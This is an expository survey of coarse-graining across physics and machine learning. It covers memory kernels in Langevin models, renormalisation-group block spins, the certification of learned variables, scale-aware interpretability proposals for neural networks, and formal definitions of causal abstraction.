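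*F*(*t*) is the noise. The discarded atoms exert a force that fluctuates around its mean, and at the start *F* equals the actual force minus the mean force. *A Systematic Analysis of the Memory term in Coarse-Grained models* (Di Pasquale, Hudson and colleagues, 2020) computes *F* at later times by letting the atoms move while holding the beads in place, which works for a suitable choice of beads.

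Memory and noise have the same origin, so a modeller cannot choose them independently. At equilibrium, the memory kernel is the correlation between the noise at two moments a time *s* apart, divided by *kT*:

*K*(*s*) = average of *F*(0)*F*(*s*) / *kT*.

Physicists call this a fluctuation–dissipation relation. A model with friction but no noise would lose energy until it stopped moving, and one with noise but no friction would keep heating up.

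The exact equation is no easier to solve than the original system, because computing *F* still requires all the atoms. Vroylandt and Monmarché (2022), in *Position-dependent memory kernel in generalized Langevin equations*, note that the equation becomes approximate when a modeller replaces *F* with a random process. They also show that *K* generally has to depend on the bead's position as well as on time. In their simulation of two particles among 510 solvent particles, the size of the noise varied strongly with the distance between the two, and extreme values were more common than in the bell-shaped distribution modellers usually assume.

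### When the memory becomes friction

The equation becomes simpler if the discarded variables relax much faster than the retained ones. *K*(*s*) then falls to zero before the velocity has changed noticeably, so we can replace *V*(*t*−*s*) with *V*(*t*) and take it out of the integral. This leaves −Γ*V*(*t*), where Γ is the total area under *K*, which is ordinary friction that depends only on the present velocity. The classic theory of Brownian motion assumes this separation of timescales for a large particle in a fluid, because the fluid's molecules collide with the particle on a far shorter timescale than that of its own motion.

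The approximation improves as *y* responds faster. In the linear example, we can speed up *y* by increasing *k* in d*y*/d*t* = *k*(*x* − *y*). If *y* keeps up with *x* almost perfectly, we can set *y* = *x*, which gives the memoryless model d*x*/d*t* = 0.2*x*, with a growth rate of 0.2. The true long-run rate is 0.105 when *k* = 1, 0.182 when *k* = 10 and 0.198 when *k* = 100.

Fast relaxation justifies replacing the memory with friction, but not deleting it. Hudson and Li (2018), in *Coarse-graining of overdamped Langevin dynamics via the Mori-Zwanzig formalism*, demonstrate the difference with a particle that moves in a winding valley. Its energy is

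*x*² + 10(2 sin(10*x*) − *y*)²,

so the particle stays close to the curve *y* = 2 sin(10*x*) while it drifts towards the lowest point, at *x* = 0. They keep *x* and discard *y*. The potential of mean force is then just *x*², plus a constant. It contains no trace of the winding, because at every *x* the valley is equally wide.

A model that uses only this potential goes straight to *x* = 0, whereas the real particle has to follow every bend. According to Hudson and Li's formula, the memory slows the particle by a factor of 1 + 400 cos²(10*x*), which averages about 200. Ignoring thermal noise, *x* should take roughly 70 units of time to halve, but the model without memory halves it in 0.35.

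The discarded variable does relax quickly in this example. The particle returns to the valley floor about ten times as fast as the potential of mean force would pull it towards *x* = 0. Hudson and Li could therefore replace the memory with friction that depends on position, and their model agreed well with the full simulation at every temperature they tried. A cruder version, which used the size of the noise at a single instant and ignored how long the noise lasts, behaved incorrectly.

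Di Pasquale and colleagues measured the two timescales in a one-dimensional chain of atoms grouped into beads of three. When all the atoms had the same mass, the noise correlation decayed in 0.027 units of time and the bead momentum correlation in 0.12. When the outer two atoms of each bead were a hundred times heavier, the times were 0.29 and 1.0. In both cases, the noise correlation decayed only three to five times as fast as the momentum correlation.

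Di Pasquale and colleagues also proved that the relative error from replacing the memory with friction shrinks roughly in proportion to the ratio of these times, if *K* falls off approximately exponentially or faster and the rest of the integrand is smooth. For the two chains, the ratios suggest errors of about 23% and 30%. These figures estimate the size of the bound without its unknown constants, and are not measured errors. Because they are so large, Di Pasquale and colleagues recommend checking the results of such a simulation carefully.

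### Why coarse-grained molecules move too fast

Molecules move too fast in most coarse-grained simulations, and *Understanding and modeling polymers* (2022) gives two reasons. The simulations usually move the beads according to the fitted potential alone, which leaves out the friction from the discarded atoms. The fitted energy landscape also tends to be smoother than the atomistic one.

John explains the lost friction with two molecules whose atoms interlock, which stops them from immediately sliding past each other, whereas round beads cannot interlock. *Thermodynamically Consistent Coarse-Graining of Polymers* (2015) illustrates the smoother energy landscape with ethane, two CH₃ groups joined by a bond. In the atomistic model, the groups must cross energy barriers to rotate relative to each other, but if each group becomes a single bead, they rotate freely. Coarse-grained polymers can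 diffuse orders of magnitude too fast as a result.

The extra speed is useful when only equilibrium averages matter, because the simulation explores more arrangements in the same computing time. When the speed of a process matters, the simplest correction is to add friction. In *Modeling Diffusive Dynamics in Adaptive Resolution Simulation of Liquid Water* (2007), one-bead water diffused at the same rate as all-atom water only when its friction was set to 15 per picosecond, compared with 5 in the all-atom simulation. The spacing between molecules agreed in both cases, so checking the liquid's structure would not have revealed the wrong speed.

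Adding friction corrects the overall speed but not errors in the barriers. The time needed to cross a barrier grows roughly exponentially with its height. If coarse-graining lowers one barrier by 1 *kT* and another by 3 *kT*, crossings of the first become about 2.7 times faster and crossings of the second about 20 times faster. No single rescaling of time can correct both, and the molecule may also take the wrong route.

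*Recent progress towards chemically-specific coarse-grained simulation models with consistent dynamical properties* (2019) describes three remedies. Modellers can add the missing terms of the Mori–Zwanzig equation, rescale time using an empirical rule for a particular class of systems, or adjust the potential until its main barriers are right. *Understanding Dynamics in Coarse-Grained Models* (2022) looks for a more general rescaling rule, based on a relationship between a liquid's diffusion rate and its entropy.

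A model that ignores memory in friction can also predict change that is too slow. *Fast protein folding is governed by memory-dependent friction* (2022) and *Memory and Friction* (2024) report on atomistic simulations of fast-folding proteins, described by a single variable, *Q*, that measures how much of the folded structure is in place. The researchers extracted the free energy and friction along *Q* from the simulations and used them in a memoryless model to predict folding and unfolding times. Across eight proteins, the simulated transitions were up to ten times faster than predicted, possibly because the surroundings respond too slowly to exert their full resistance when a protein folds or unfolds quickly.

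The results show that memory can matter a great deal even for a well-chosen variable. Earlier work had argued that *Q* is the best variable for identifying the transition between folded and unfolded states, which researchers often take as a sign that memory hardly matters. Including memory improved the predictions overall, but not for three of the proteins. One of these was chignolin, the miniature protein from Venturin and Clementi's experiment.

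### A bound on the error

Measurements like these apply only to the systems that researchers have simulated. Legoll and Lelièvre (2009), in *Effective dynamics using conditional expectations*, proved a bound for a whole class of systems, in which particles move down the slope of an energy function while receiving random kicks, and friction is so strong that they have no inertia. The coarse-grained model follows a single variable and has no memory. At each value, the variable moves with the average velocity over the fibre, plus noise. The model's equilibrium is correct by construction.

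The bound has the form

error(*t*) ≤ *C* × [*D*(0) − *D*(*t*)].

Here error(*t*) is the relative entropy between the variable's true distribution at time *t* and the model's, and *D*(*t*) is the relative entropy between the full system's distribution and equilibrium. Since *D*(*t*) is never negative, the error never exceeds *C* × *D*(0), however long the simulation runs.

The theorem assumes that the model and the real system start with the same distribution of the coarse variable. It also assumes that the discarded variables satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with the same constant in every fibre. Roughly, this means that if we held the coarse variable fixed, the discarded ones would approach equilibrium at or above a minimum rate. A high barrier within a fibre makes that rate very low, because the system can get stuck on one side. The theorem also assumes that the force on the coarse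 variable doesn't depend too sharply on the discarded ones. *C* is small when this dependence is weak compared with that minimum rate.

Hudson and Li apply the theorem to their winding valley. When *kT* = 1, *C* is a quarter of the square of the valley's maximum slope. That slope is 20, so *C* is 100, and the bound guarantees very little. For a valley with a maximum slope of 0.2, *C* would be 0.01.

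Later papers extend the result to other systems. *Quantification of coarse-graining error in Langevin and overdamped Langevin dynamics* (2017) covers several coarse variables at once. *Quantitative coarse-graining of Markov chains* (2022) proves a similar bound for Markov chains, and the state map affects the constant in that bound only through the rate of relaxation within the fibres.

These bounds compare distributions at one moment at a time, so they can miss errors in speed. If the system starts at equilibrium, *D*(0) is zero and the bound correctly guarantees no error, since both distributions stay at equilibrium. But in the winding valley, the model's particle still moves from place to place far too quickly, and detecting this requires comparing positions at two or more times. *Pathwise estimates for an effective dynamics* (2016) therefore studies how far the model deviates from the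 real system along whole trajectories.

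## When can fine detail be ignored altogether?

The atoms that a coarse-grained molecular model discards still affect it, through the entropy in the potential of mean force and through friction and memory. But near some phase transitions, most microscopic details have no effect on certain large-scale properties, and physicists can use the renormalisation group to work out in advance which details those are.

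### Block spins

The standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of a grid of spins that each point up or down. Two neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. The coupling *K* is the strength of this interaction divided by the temperature.

At low temperatures most spins align, and above a critical temperature *T*c thermal motion destroys the alignment. The correlation length, the distance over which spins tend to align, grows without limit as the temperature approaches *T*c. At *T*c the grid has aligned patches of every size, so its statistics are the same at every magnification.

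In 1966 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed dividing the grid into blocks and replacing each block with a single spin. With two-by-two blocks, the new spin can take the majority value of the four old ones. We then shrink the grid by a factor *b* = 2 to restore the original spacing, and repeat. Because the spacing stays the same, we can describe each round as a change in the couplings, *K*′ = *R*(*K*).

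For a one-dimensional chain, the calculation is exact. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a quantum mechanics textbook, explains that summing over every other spin gives another Ising chain with a new coupling and nothing else. The rule is

tanh *K*′ = (tanh *K*)².

If *K* starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 over four rounds. The chain therefore looks like a row of independent coin tosses from far enough away, at any temperature above absolute zero.

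In two dimensions, each round also creates couplings between more distant spins and among larger groups of spins, so *K* becomes a long list, and physicists usually have to approximate *R*.

### Details that grow and details that fade

A fixed point is a set of couplings that a round leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, we can split any small change in the couplings into separate perturbations. Each round multiplies a perturbation by *b*^*y*, where the exponent *y* depends on the perturbation. Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, obtain these exponents from the derivatives of the new couplings with respect to the old. Perturbations with positive *y* grow and are called relevant, while those with negative *y* shrink and are called irrelevant.

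The two-dimensional Ising model has two relevant perturbations, a change in temperature and an external magnetic field. For temperature, *y* = 1, so a magnet 1% above *T*c behaves like one 2% above after one round and like one 16% above after four. A perturbation with *y* = −2 would shrink to 1/256 of its size over four rounds.

The exponent *y* also determines how fast the correlation length grows near *T*c. Each round halves the correlation length, measured in grid spacings, and doubles the distance from *T*c, so the correlation length is proportional to 1/|*T* − *T*c|. In general, it is proportional to |*T* − *T*c|^(−*ν*), with *ν* = 1/*y*, so *ν* = 1 here.

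Systems that flow to the same fixed point have the same exponents and form a universality class. The two-dimensional Ising class includes certain magnets, gases and alloys. All are two-dimensional, with forces of short enough range and an up–down symmetry or its equivalent. In a fluid, swapping a dense region for a sparse one is equivalent to flipping a spin.

A physicist can therefore predict *ν* for a material that nobody has measured by checking only the dimension, the symmetry and the range of the forces, since the shape of the lattice is already classified as irrelevant in the theory. Lumpability, by contrast, has to be checked separately for each Markov chain.

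Irrelevant details can still affect other quantities. The critical temperature *T*c is 2.27 on a square lattice and 3.64 on a triangular one, in units of the interaction strength, although the exponent *ν* is 1 on both. The classification of details as relevant or irrelevant also holds only near the fixed point, and strong disorder or long-range forces can take a system to a different one. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) points out that Kadanoff's original argument assumed that repeated blocking converges and that different lattices share a fixed point.

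### A coarse-graining learned from samples

Kadanoff could choose sensible blocks because physicists already understood magnets. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) trained a neural network to find a coarse-graining from sampled spin configurations, without giving it the energy function or a rule for forming block spins.

They divided the grid into a small block, a buffer around the block, and an environment beyond the buffer. The network compresses the block into a coarse variable *h*, and training maximises the mutual information between *h* and the environment *E*:

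*I*(*h*; *E*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *e*) log [*p*(*h*, *e*) / (*p*(*h*) *p*(*e*))].

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are independent. For example, if *h* and a distant spin are each up half the time and agree 75% of the time, they share 0.19 bits. Without the buffer, the network could score well by recording details of the block that influence only the spins just outside it.

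For two-by-two blocks, where every spin is on the edge, the network weighted all four spins equally, which amounts to majority rule. This result does not generalize to larger blocks. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel used those, the network gave most weight to the spins along the edge, which interact most directly with the rest of the grid.

They then applied the method to grids of 128 by 128 spins for up to four rounds. Grids that started below *T*c became more ordered and those that started above it became less ordered, which let them locate *T*c to within 1%. They estimated *ν* as 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1. This estimate rules out the three-dimensional Ising model, for which *ν* is 0.63, but only barely rules out the two-dimensional Potts model with three spin directions, for which *ν* is 0.83.

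The exponent is also a weak test of whether the network found the right variable. Koch-Janusz and Ringel argue that an exact round of renormalisation preserves critical behaviour whichever coarse variables one picks. A good choice matters because it keeps the new couplings simple and short-ranged, so one can drop the other couplings and run another round.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's second, harder test used dimers, which are tiles that each cover two neighbouring sites of a grid, with every site belonging to exactly one tile. The variables that matter at large scales are quantities that behave like electric fields, which physicists derive through a mathematical mapping, rather than the tiles themselves. They also added pairs of spins that always fluctuate together, a conspicuous pattern with no long-range effect. The network recovered the fields and gave the spin pairs no weight.

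A similar network trained to reproduce the data did the opposite. When it had only a few hidden units, it used them to track the spin pairs. Coarse-graining with those units would have discarded the dimers in the first round. This contradicts an earlier claim by the physicists Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab that such networks perform renormalisation automatically. Whether a network keeps the relevant variables depends on its training objective.

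*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) explains why rewarding mutual information works. The most relevant quantities are those whose correlations fall off most slowly with distance, so they carry the most information across a wide buffer. For systems that a field theory describes, Gordon and colleagues proved that the best strongly compressed summary of a block depends only on its most relevant quantity, which in the Ising model is the magnetisation. Their formula closely matched a numerical solution for a cylinder only three spins around.

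### Certifying a learned variable

A learned variable can predict well without being the variable that governs a system. Freeborn (2026) calls such a variable a proxy in *Certifying Learned Variables* and gives the example of an image classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow. The classifier can label every picture in a collection correctly and still fail on a photo of a wolf indoors.

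An effective variable, in contrast, keeps the same relationship to the system's behaviour under every change that the relevant theory treats as irrelevant. Freeborn considers a variable certified when there is good reason to believe that its relationship is invariant under those changes.

The range of changes has to be fixed independently of the variable's successes. Otherwise one could call the change relevant after each failure, and every variable would pass. Testing on more data of the same kind doesn't help, because a thousand more outdoor photographs would not reveal the problem with the wolf classifier.

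The learned Ising variable passes, according to Freeborn, on the combined strength of three pieces of evidence:

- The renormalisation group specifies the range. It includes changes of lattice shape and weak couplings between more distant spins, but excludes changes of dimension or symmetry.
- The theorem by Gordon and colleagues links the training objective to the quantities that control long-range behaviour.
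- The method gives correct answers where the answers are known. Besides the estimate of *ν*, later work on dimers obtained a scaling exponent of 1.00037, compared with an exact value of 1.

None of this depends on recognising the learned rule as majority rule, so a variable that nobody could interpret might pass in the same way. But the theorem describes an ideal objective, and researchers have tested the method directly on only a few lattice models, so the extension to the rest of the class comes from the theory. The certificate also doesn't cover relevant changes or systems outside the class.

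### Why softness does not pass yet

When a liquid cools quickly enough to become a glass, its particles slow down by many orders of magnitude, but their arrangement hardly changes. In 2015 Ekin Cubuk and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a particle's surroundings whether the particle was about to move. The classifier's score, called softness, is a weighted sum of measurements of the distances and angles between neighbouring particles.

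Softness predicts well. In simulations, about 90% of the particles on the verge of moving had positive softness. The probability that a particle with softness *S* moves at temperature *T* also fits the formula

*P* ∝ exp[Σ(*S*) − Δ*E*(*S*)/*T*],

where Σ is an entropy term and Δ*E* is an energy barrier that varies roughly linearly with softness.

Freeborn nevertheless concludes that nobody can certify softness at present. Physicists have no agreed theory of glass that specifies which changes in material, density or preparation should leave this formula intact. They also disagree about whether local structure governs the slowdown, which some theories attribute mainly to the way movement spreads from one region to another.

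Swain, Ridout and Nemenman tested the method in 2024 on a solvable model whose barrier they had set themselves. With realistic amounts of data, the method consistently underestimated the barrier, even though its predictions remained accurate and the formula appeared to fit.

None of this shows that softness is a proxy. A theory could still support it with a testable prediction made in advance, for example that a change of density alters how many particles are soft but not how softness affects the barrier. Freeborn points to existing models that yield new predictions from softness, but their assumptions are still changing, so a failed prediction might only lead to another revision.

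### Looking for scales in a neural network

No accepted theory specifies which details of a neural network are irrelevant, so networks currently resemble glasses more than magnets. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose to develop such a theory from renormalisation, though they do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense.

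Their first problem is to decide what "scale" means. In a magnet it is distance, but the neurons in a layer have no natural distances between them. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates:

| Candidate scale | Coarse end | Fine end |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise | Overall composition | Textures and edges |
| Length of text in a language model | Topic, setting, speaker | Grammar and individual words |
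| Eigenvalues of a kernel, a measure of how similarly a network treats two inputs | Patterns with large eigenvalues | Patterns with small eigenvalues |
| Size of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features | "Scientist" | "Einstein", "Turing" |

They distinguish implicit renormalisation, the compression a network learns during training, from explicit renormalisation, the compression an analyst applies afterwards. Diffusion models are their main example of the implicit kind, and sparse autoencoders are an explicit tool. An explicit tool should match the scales the network learned, because if it splits features more finely than the network does, the extra detail comes from the tool.

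An analyst would start with a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and a list of behaviours to preserve within a stated error. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the influence of everything else. Ideally, the bound would guarantee that no change confined to the discarded features could alter a chosen behaviour by more than a small amount ε. Greenspan and colleagues call this separation of scales. It resembles the separation of timescales that lets modellers replace memory effects with friction, but it would have to hold for harmful and improbable changes as well as typical ones. Such a bound would limit how much dangerous behaviour could go undetected in a network's fine detail.

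Ranking features by how much they vary is not enough to obtain this bound. Suppose the output of a small network is 0.1 times one hidden unit plus 10 times another, and the two units vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The second unit then accounts for only 0.01% of the variance in the activations but half the variance in the output, and an intervention that raises its value by 5 raises the output by 50. A useful bound must therefore account for how the rest of the network uses a feature and how large a change to that feature the bound allows.

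This is still a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues present no such bound for a trained network, and they leave a toy model of renormalisation, and a general tool based on it, to future work. They expect the first guarantees to hold in toy models and under restricted conditions. They think a probabilistic bound is more achievable than a strict one, but a worst-case guarantee would need a strict bound.

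Networks may have no fixed points, and even a coarse description may need a great many features. Ignoring features that shrink under coarse-graining is also risky, because removing them can still change large-scale behaviour. Physicists call features that do this dangerously irrelevant perturbations.

### Evidence from trained networks

Some of the best evidence for a natural cutoff comes from Gaussian processes, which describe very wide networks in an idealised limit. Greenspan and colleagues review work by Howard and colleagues, who showed that a pattern is effectively unlearnable if its kernel eigenvalue is far below the noise variance divided by the number of training examples. With a noise variance of 1 and 10,000 examples, the threshold is 0.0001. Dropping the patterns below it and adjusting the noise to compensate gives a theory that predicts how prediction error falls with more data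 on many real data sets. However, the theory only covers average error, so it doesn't predict what happens when someone changes a network's internal states.

Diffusion models provide evidence from networks in practical use. Sclocchi and colleagues added noise to images and had a model remove it. As their theory predicted, at a critical amount of noise the model abruptly stopped recovering the original class of image. The result supports the idea that noise level separates coarse features from fine ones, but it does not bound how much the fine features affect the coarse ones.

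*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses block spins more directly to study grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. The researchers applied block spins with *b* = 2 to trained networks near this transition and summarised the couplings by two averages, one for nearest neighbours and one for next-nearest neighbours. They then fitted the map from the averages before blocking to those after it. The exponents from this map agreed with direct measurements to within 1 to 10%.

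That agreement is good evidence that renormalisation describes the transition. It is weaker evidence that other details are irrelevant, because the researchers reduced the couplings to two numbers before fitting the map. They would have had to keep more couplings to see whether the extra ones shrink.

Other results suggest that the analogy with magnets is imperfect. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) connects fixed points to neural scaling laws, the regular improvement of networks with more data or a larger size. But it also finds that the usual scaling exponents are not well defined for networks, because interactions in its theory are not local and the kernel's eigenvalues are discrete. It replaces each exponent with an interval.

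There is also evidence against keeping only the largest components of a network's weight matrices. Greenspan and colleagues cite *Small Singular Values Matter*, an analysis by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow of transformers, the networks behind most language models. As the title indicates, the small components can be important too.

A few components can dominate without the rest being irrelevant in the physicist's sense. Freeborn similarly distinguishes universality from sloppiness. A model is sloppy, as many are, when its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on the others. Sloppiness helps explain why short descriptions often predict well, but it does not identify the changes under which they will still predict well.

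A more direct test would be to first classify some directions in a network as irrelevant, then perturb the activations along them and measure how much the chosen behaviours change. Greenspan and colleagues propose such a test for directions with small eigenvalues, but report no results from it.

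## What does causal abstraction require?

Unlike most of the physical conditions described so far, causal abstraction must hold under interventions. Its definition therefore has to specify which interventions count and how interventions on one level correspond to interventions on the other. Researchers have tightened the definition several times because, under the early versions, one model could count as an abstraction of another even when the two clearly did not describe the same system.

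### One condition for every intervention

Let *L* be the fine-grained model and *H* the coarse-grained one. Write *H*(*i*) for the state that *H* reaches under an intervention *i*, and *L*(ω(*i*)) for the state that *L* reaches under the corresponding change. The core condition is

τ(*L*(ω(*i*))) = *H*(*i*) for every allowed intervention *i*.

If there are several allowed ways to carry out *i*, such as flipping a light switch or removing the bulb, the condition must hold for each of them.

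A causal model also has background variables, whose values come from outside the model. A full set of these values is called a context. Rubenstein and colleagues treat the context as random, so in their version both sides of the equation are probability distributions. They call *H* an exact transformation of *L* if the distributions match under every allowed intervention. Every intervention on *H* must have at least one counterpart in *L*, and the correspondence must respect order. For example, if someone removes one bulb and then a second, the coarse-grained model must be able to represent both steps in that order.

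Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The coarse-grained model keeps the advertisements, each group's number of yes votes, and the winner. It is an exact transformation of the voter-level model if the only interventions allowed are running or pulling advertisements. Fixing voter 3's vote has no counterpart in the coarse-grained model, because it does not determine the group's total.

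Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call an abstraction upward if ω runs from fine to coarse, as in most of these papers, and downward if it runs from coarse to fine. A downward abstraction can specify only which fine-grained variables to set for a given coarse-grained variable, and leave the matching of values to τ. Lorenz and Tull show that many standard definitions fit the downward form, although they are usually stated in the upward one.

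### Closing the loopholes

Exact transformations can relate models with different causal mechanisms. Suppose that in *L* a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, while in *H* the lamp is always on. Both models have the same two variables, and τ leaves them unchanged. If the switch is on in every context with nonzero probability, and there are no interventions, the two models give the same distribution, so *H* is an exact transformation of *L*.

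Beckers and Halpern's first remedy is the uniform transformation, which requires a match for every probability distribution over the contexts of *L*. *H* now fails because it cannot produce a dark lamp when the switch is off. If the set of interventions is countable, the requirement is met exactly when each context of *L* can be paired with a context of *H* so that the core condition holds in every context separately.

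A uniform transformation still leaves the modeller free to choose ω. For example, a switch might control a lamp in one model but have no connection to it in another. The only allowed interventions in the connected model set the switch, while those in the unconnected model set the switch and the lamp together, either both on or both off. If ω pairs these interventions, the two models always agree, and each is a uniform transformation of the other.

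The next definition, τ-abstraction, removes this freedom by deriving ω from τ. In the left adder, the first hidden unit holds *a* + *b*. If τ maps the set of all states in which that unit is 9, whatever the values of everything else, to exactly the coarse-grained states in which *S* = 9, then overwriting the unit with 9 counts as "set *S* to 9". If τ gives a set that does not correspond to fixing any coarse-grained variables, as with voter 3, the intervention has no counterpart. In the lamp example, τ changes nothing, so setting the switch can correspond only to setting the switch.

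A τ-abstraction also requires every coarse-grained state to correspond, under τ, to at least one fine-grained state. Without this requirement, one could add a variable called *mode* to the description of the adder, write nonsensical rules that apply only when *mode* is 0, and define τ so that *mode* is always 1. No experiment on the network could then show that those rules are wrong.

The same rule excludes an even cruder trick, in which the two models are unrelated, the only allowed intervention is doing nothing, and τ sends every state of one model to a single state that the other can reach. Requiring uniform transformations doesn't exclude this case, contrary to what Beckers and Halpern say, because such a τ gives the same result in every context.

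A modeller can still make a τ-abstraction easier to achieve by allowing only a few interventions. Strong abstraction prevents this by requiring every possible intervention on *H* to have a counterpart in *L*, and the core condition to hold for every intervention on *L* to which τ assigns a counterpart.

Some sensible descriptions do not meet this standard. Suppose *L* contains an object's mass, velocity and height, and *H* contains its kinetic and potential energy. If we fix only the mass, every combination of energies remains possible, so the rule for deriving ω maps this intervention to no intervention on *H*. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies. The energies are still a τ-abstraction if the modeller allows only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

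Beckers and Halpern's other example is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, for which *H* counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. Turning the whole upper half black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half, so nobody can set the two counts independently.

In both examples, two coarse-grained variables depend on the same fine-grained ones. Both energies depend on mass, and both counts include the top-left pixels. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction without such overlaps. It divides the fine-grained variables into separate clusters, one for each coarse-grained variable and one for the unused variables, and computes each coarse-grained variable only from its own cluster. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most useful definition in practice, though they thought the weaker ones would suit some applications better.

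Lorenz and Tull define an even stricter version, in which each rule of *H* must match a piece of *L*. An ordinary constructive abstraction requires only that the models' responses to interventions match. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples meet the stricter standard.

### Concepts spread over several neurons

Constructive abstraction gives each coarse-grained variable its own group of neurons, but trained networks often spread several concepts over the same neurons. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to such cases. One of their examples is a small network that outputs 1 only if both its inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are 1. Its two hidden units hold, to two decimal places,

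*y*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂,
*y*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂.

This is the pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) rotated by 20 degrees. Neither unit holds *x*₁ or *x*₂ by itself, but together they determine both.

Suppose we want to set the stored value of *x*₁ to 0 and leave *x*₂ unchanged. No fixed pair of values for the hidden units does this on every input, because the units should hold 0 and 0 if *x*₂ is 0, and 0.34 and 0.94 if *x*₂ is 1. So we have to let the network compute both units as usual, undo the rotation, set the first coordinate to 0, and reapply the rotation.

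An ordinary intervention discards a variable's rule and substitutes a constant or another rule. Here the new rule uses the result of the old one. Geiger and colleagues call such a change an interventional, which they define as a function that takes a model's old rules and returns new ones.

An interventional can be almost any change to a model, but an intervention algebra is a family of interventionals that behave like fixing variables. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable must override an earlier one. Flipping a yes/no variable does not qualify, because flipping it twice restores the original rule. Fixing the digits of a number does qualify. For example, if we set the tens digit of 347 to 9 and the units digit to 1, we get 391 in either order. We can therefore treat the digits as separate variables,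 even though the model stores only one number.

Fixing the rotated coordinates also qualifies. Geiger and colleagues prove that applying any invertible transformation to a model's states produces a model that is an exact transformation of the original. An analyst can therefore transform a layer's activations and then look for a constructive abstraction in the new coordinates. This invertible transformation is called an alignment map. The definition doesn't limit the map's complexity, which can make the condition too easy to meet.

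### Why nobody can set total cholesterol to 200

An intervention can be clearly specified and still have no definite effect. For example, if we count only LDL and HDL, a person can reach a total cholesterol of 200 with 160 units of LDL and 40 of HDL, or with 120 and 80. The first mixture has more of the harmful LDL and less of the protective HDL, so setting the total to 200 has no single effect on heart disease.

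*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example in which LDL and HDL cholesterol are each either 0 (low) or 1 (high). The risk of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise. Total cholesterol is LDL + HDL, so there are two ways to set it to 1. Making only LDL high gives a risk of 0.9, and making only HDL high gives 0.1. A coarse-grained model that keeps only the total can assign only one risk to a total of 1, so it must be wrong about at least one of these interventions.

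The total breaks a requirement that Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. Let *f*(*v*, *u*) be the result of applying every variable's rule once to a state *v* in a context *u*. For any two fine-grained states *v* and *v*′, the condition is

if τ(*v*) = τ(*v*′), then τ(*f*(*v*, *u*)) = τ(*f*(*v*′, *u*)) for every context *u*.

This is Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for cellular automata, applied to the rules of a causal model. Xia and Bareinboim prove that this condition determines when a fully consistent coarse-grained model exists, provided we may replace *L* with an equivalent model. Two models are fully consistent if they agree about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who fell ill would have stayed well on another diet.

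In their example, the difference LDL − HDL meets the condition even though the sum does not. It groups "both low" with "both high", and the risk is 0.1 in each case. They caution that this works only because the model is so simple, and that continuous cholesterol levels would need more careful grouping.

Whether a grouping passes also depends on what else the description keeps. Suppose two causes, *x*₁ and *x*₂, produce two effects, *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and 2*x*₁. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same average but give the effects (2, 4) and (6, 0). A description that keeps the effects separate therefore cannot replace the causes with their average, but one that keeps only the average effect can, because that average is 3 for both inputs. Beckers and Halpern state the general rule that, in linear models of this kind, averaging works when every cause has the same total effect.

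The abstract invariance condition guarantees that a good coarse-grained model exists, but not that a particular model is good. Xia and Bareinboim imagine a cancer drug taken in two doses. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and only they benefit from the drug. Among patients who choose to take both doses, 85% recover, but if everyone had to take both, only 50% would. A coarse-grained model with the variables "took both doses" and "recovered" can reproduce all observed frequencies and still wrongly predict 85% for the intervention. Another model with the same two variables correctly predicts 50%.

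The condition also exposes errors in descriptions of neural networks. Geiger and colleagues show that every clustering used in constructive abstraction combines three steps: dropping some variables, merging others into clusters, and merging some of each cluster's values. They illustrate the steps with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its first two hidden units hold *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁, with 0 in place of any negative value. Its third holds *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the output is half the sum of all three. The three steps lead to a simple description in which the network checks which number is larger, then outputs it.

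The last step breaks the condition, although Geiger and colleagues present the result of each step as a constructive abstraction. On the inputs 3 and 1, the first two units hold 2 and 0. If we overwrite them with 0 and 2, the second number is the larger one according to the description, so its predicted output is 1. The network still outputs 3 because it uses only the sum of those two units. The description gives the right output for every undisturbed input, but the network never selects one number over the other.

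One way to make a mixed variable usable is to restrict the interventions allowed on it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* already made the allowed interventions part of the model, and *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state how they carry out each coarse-grained intervention. Replacing LDL and HDL with their sum introduces less error if doctors prescribe only diets that affect the two similarly than if they can prescribe any diet. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that when a wider range of interventions is allowed, there may be no adequate causal graph for total cholesterol and heart disease, whichever way the arrow points. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) instead tries to do without the abstract invariance condition.

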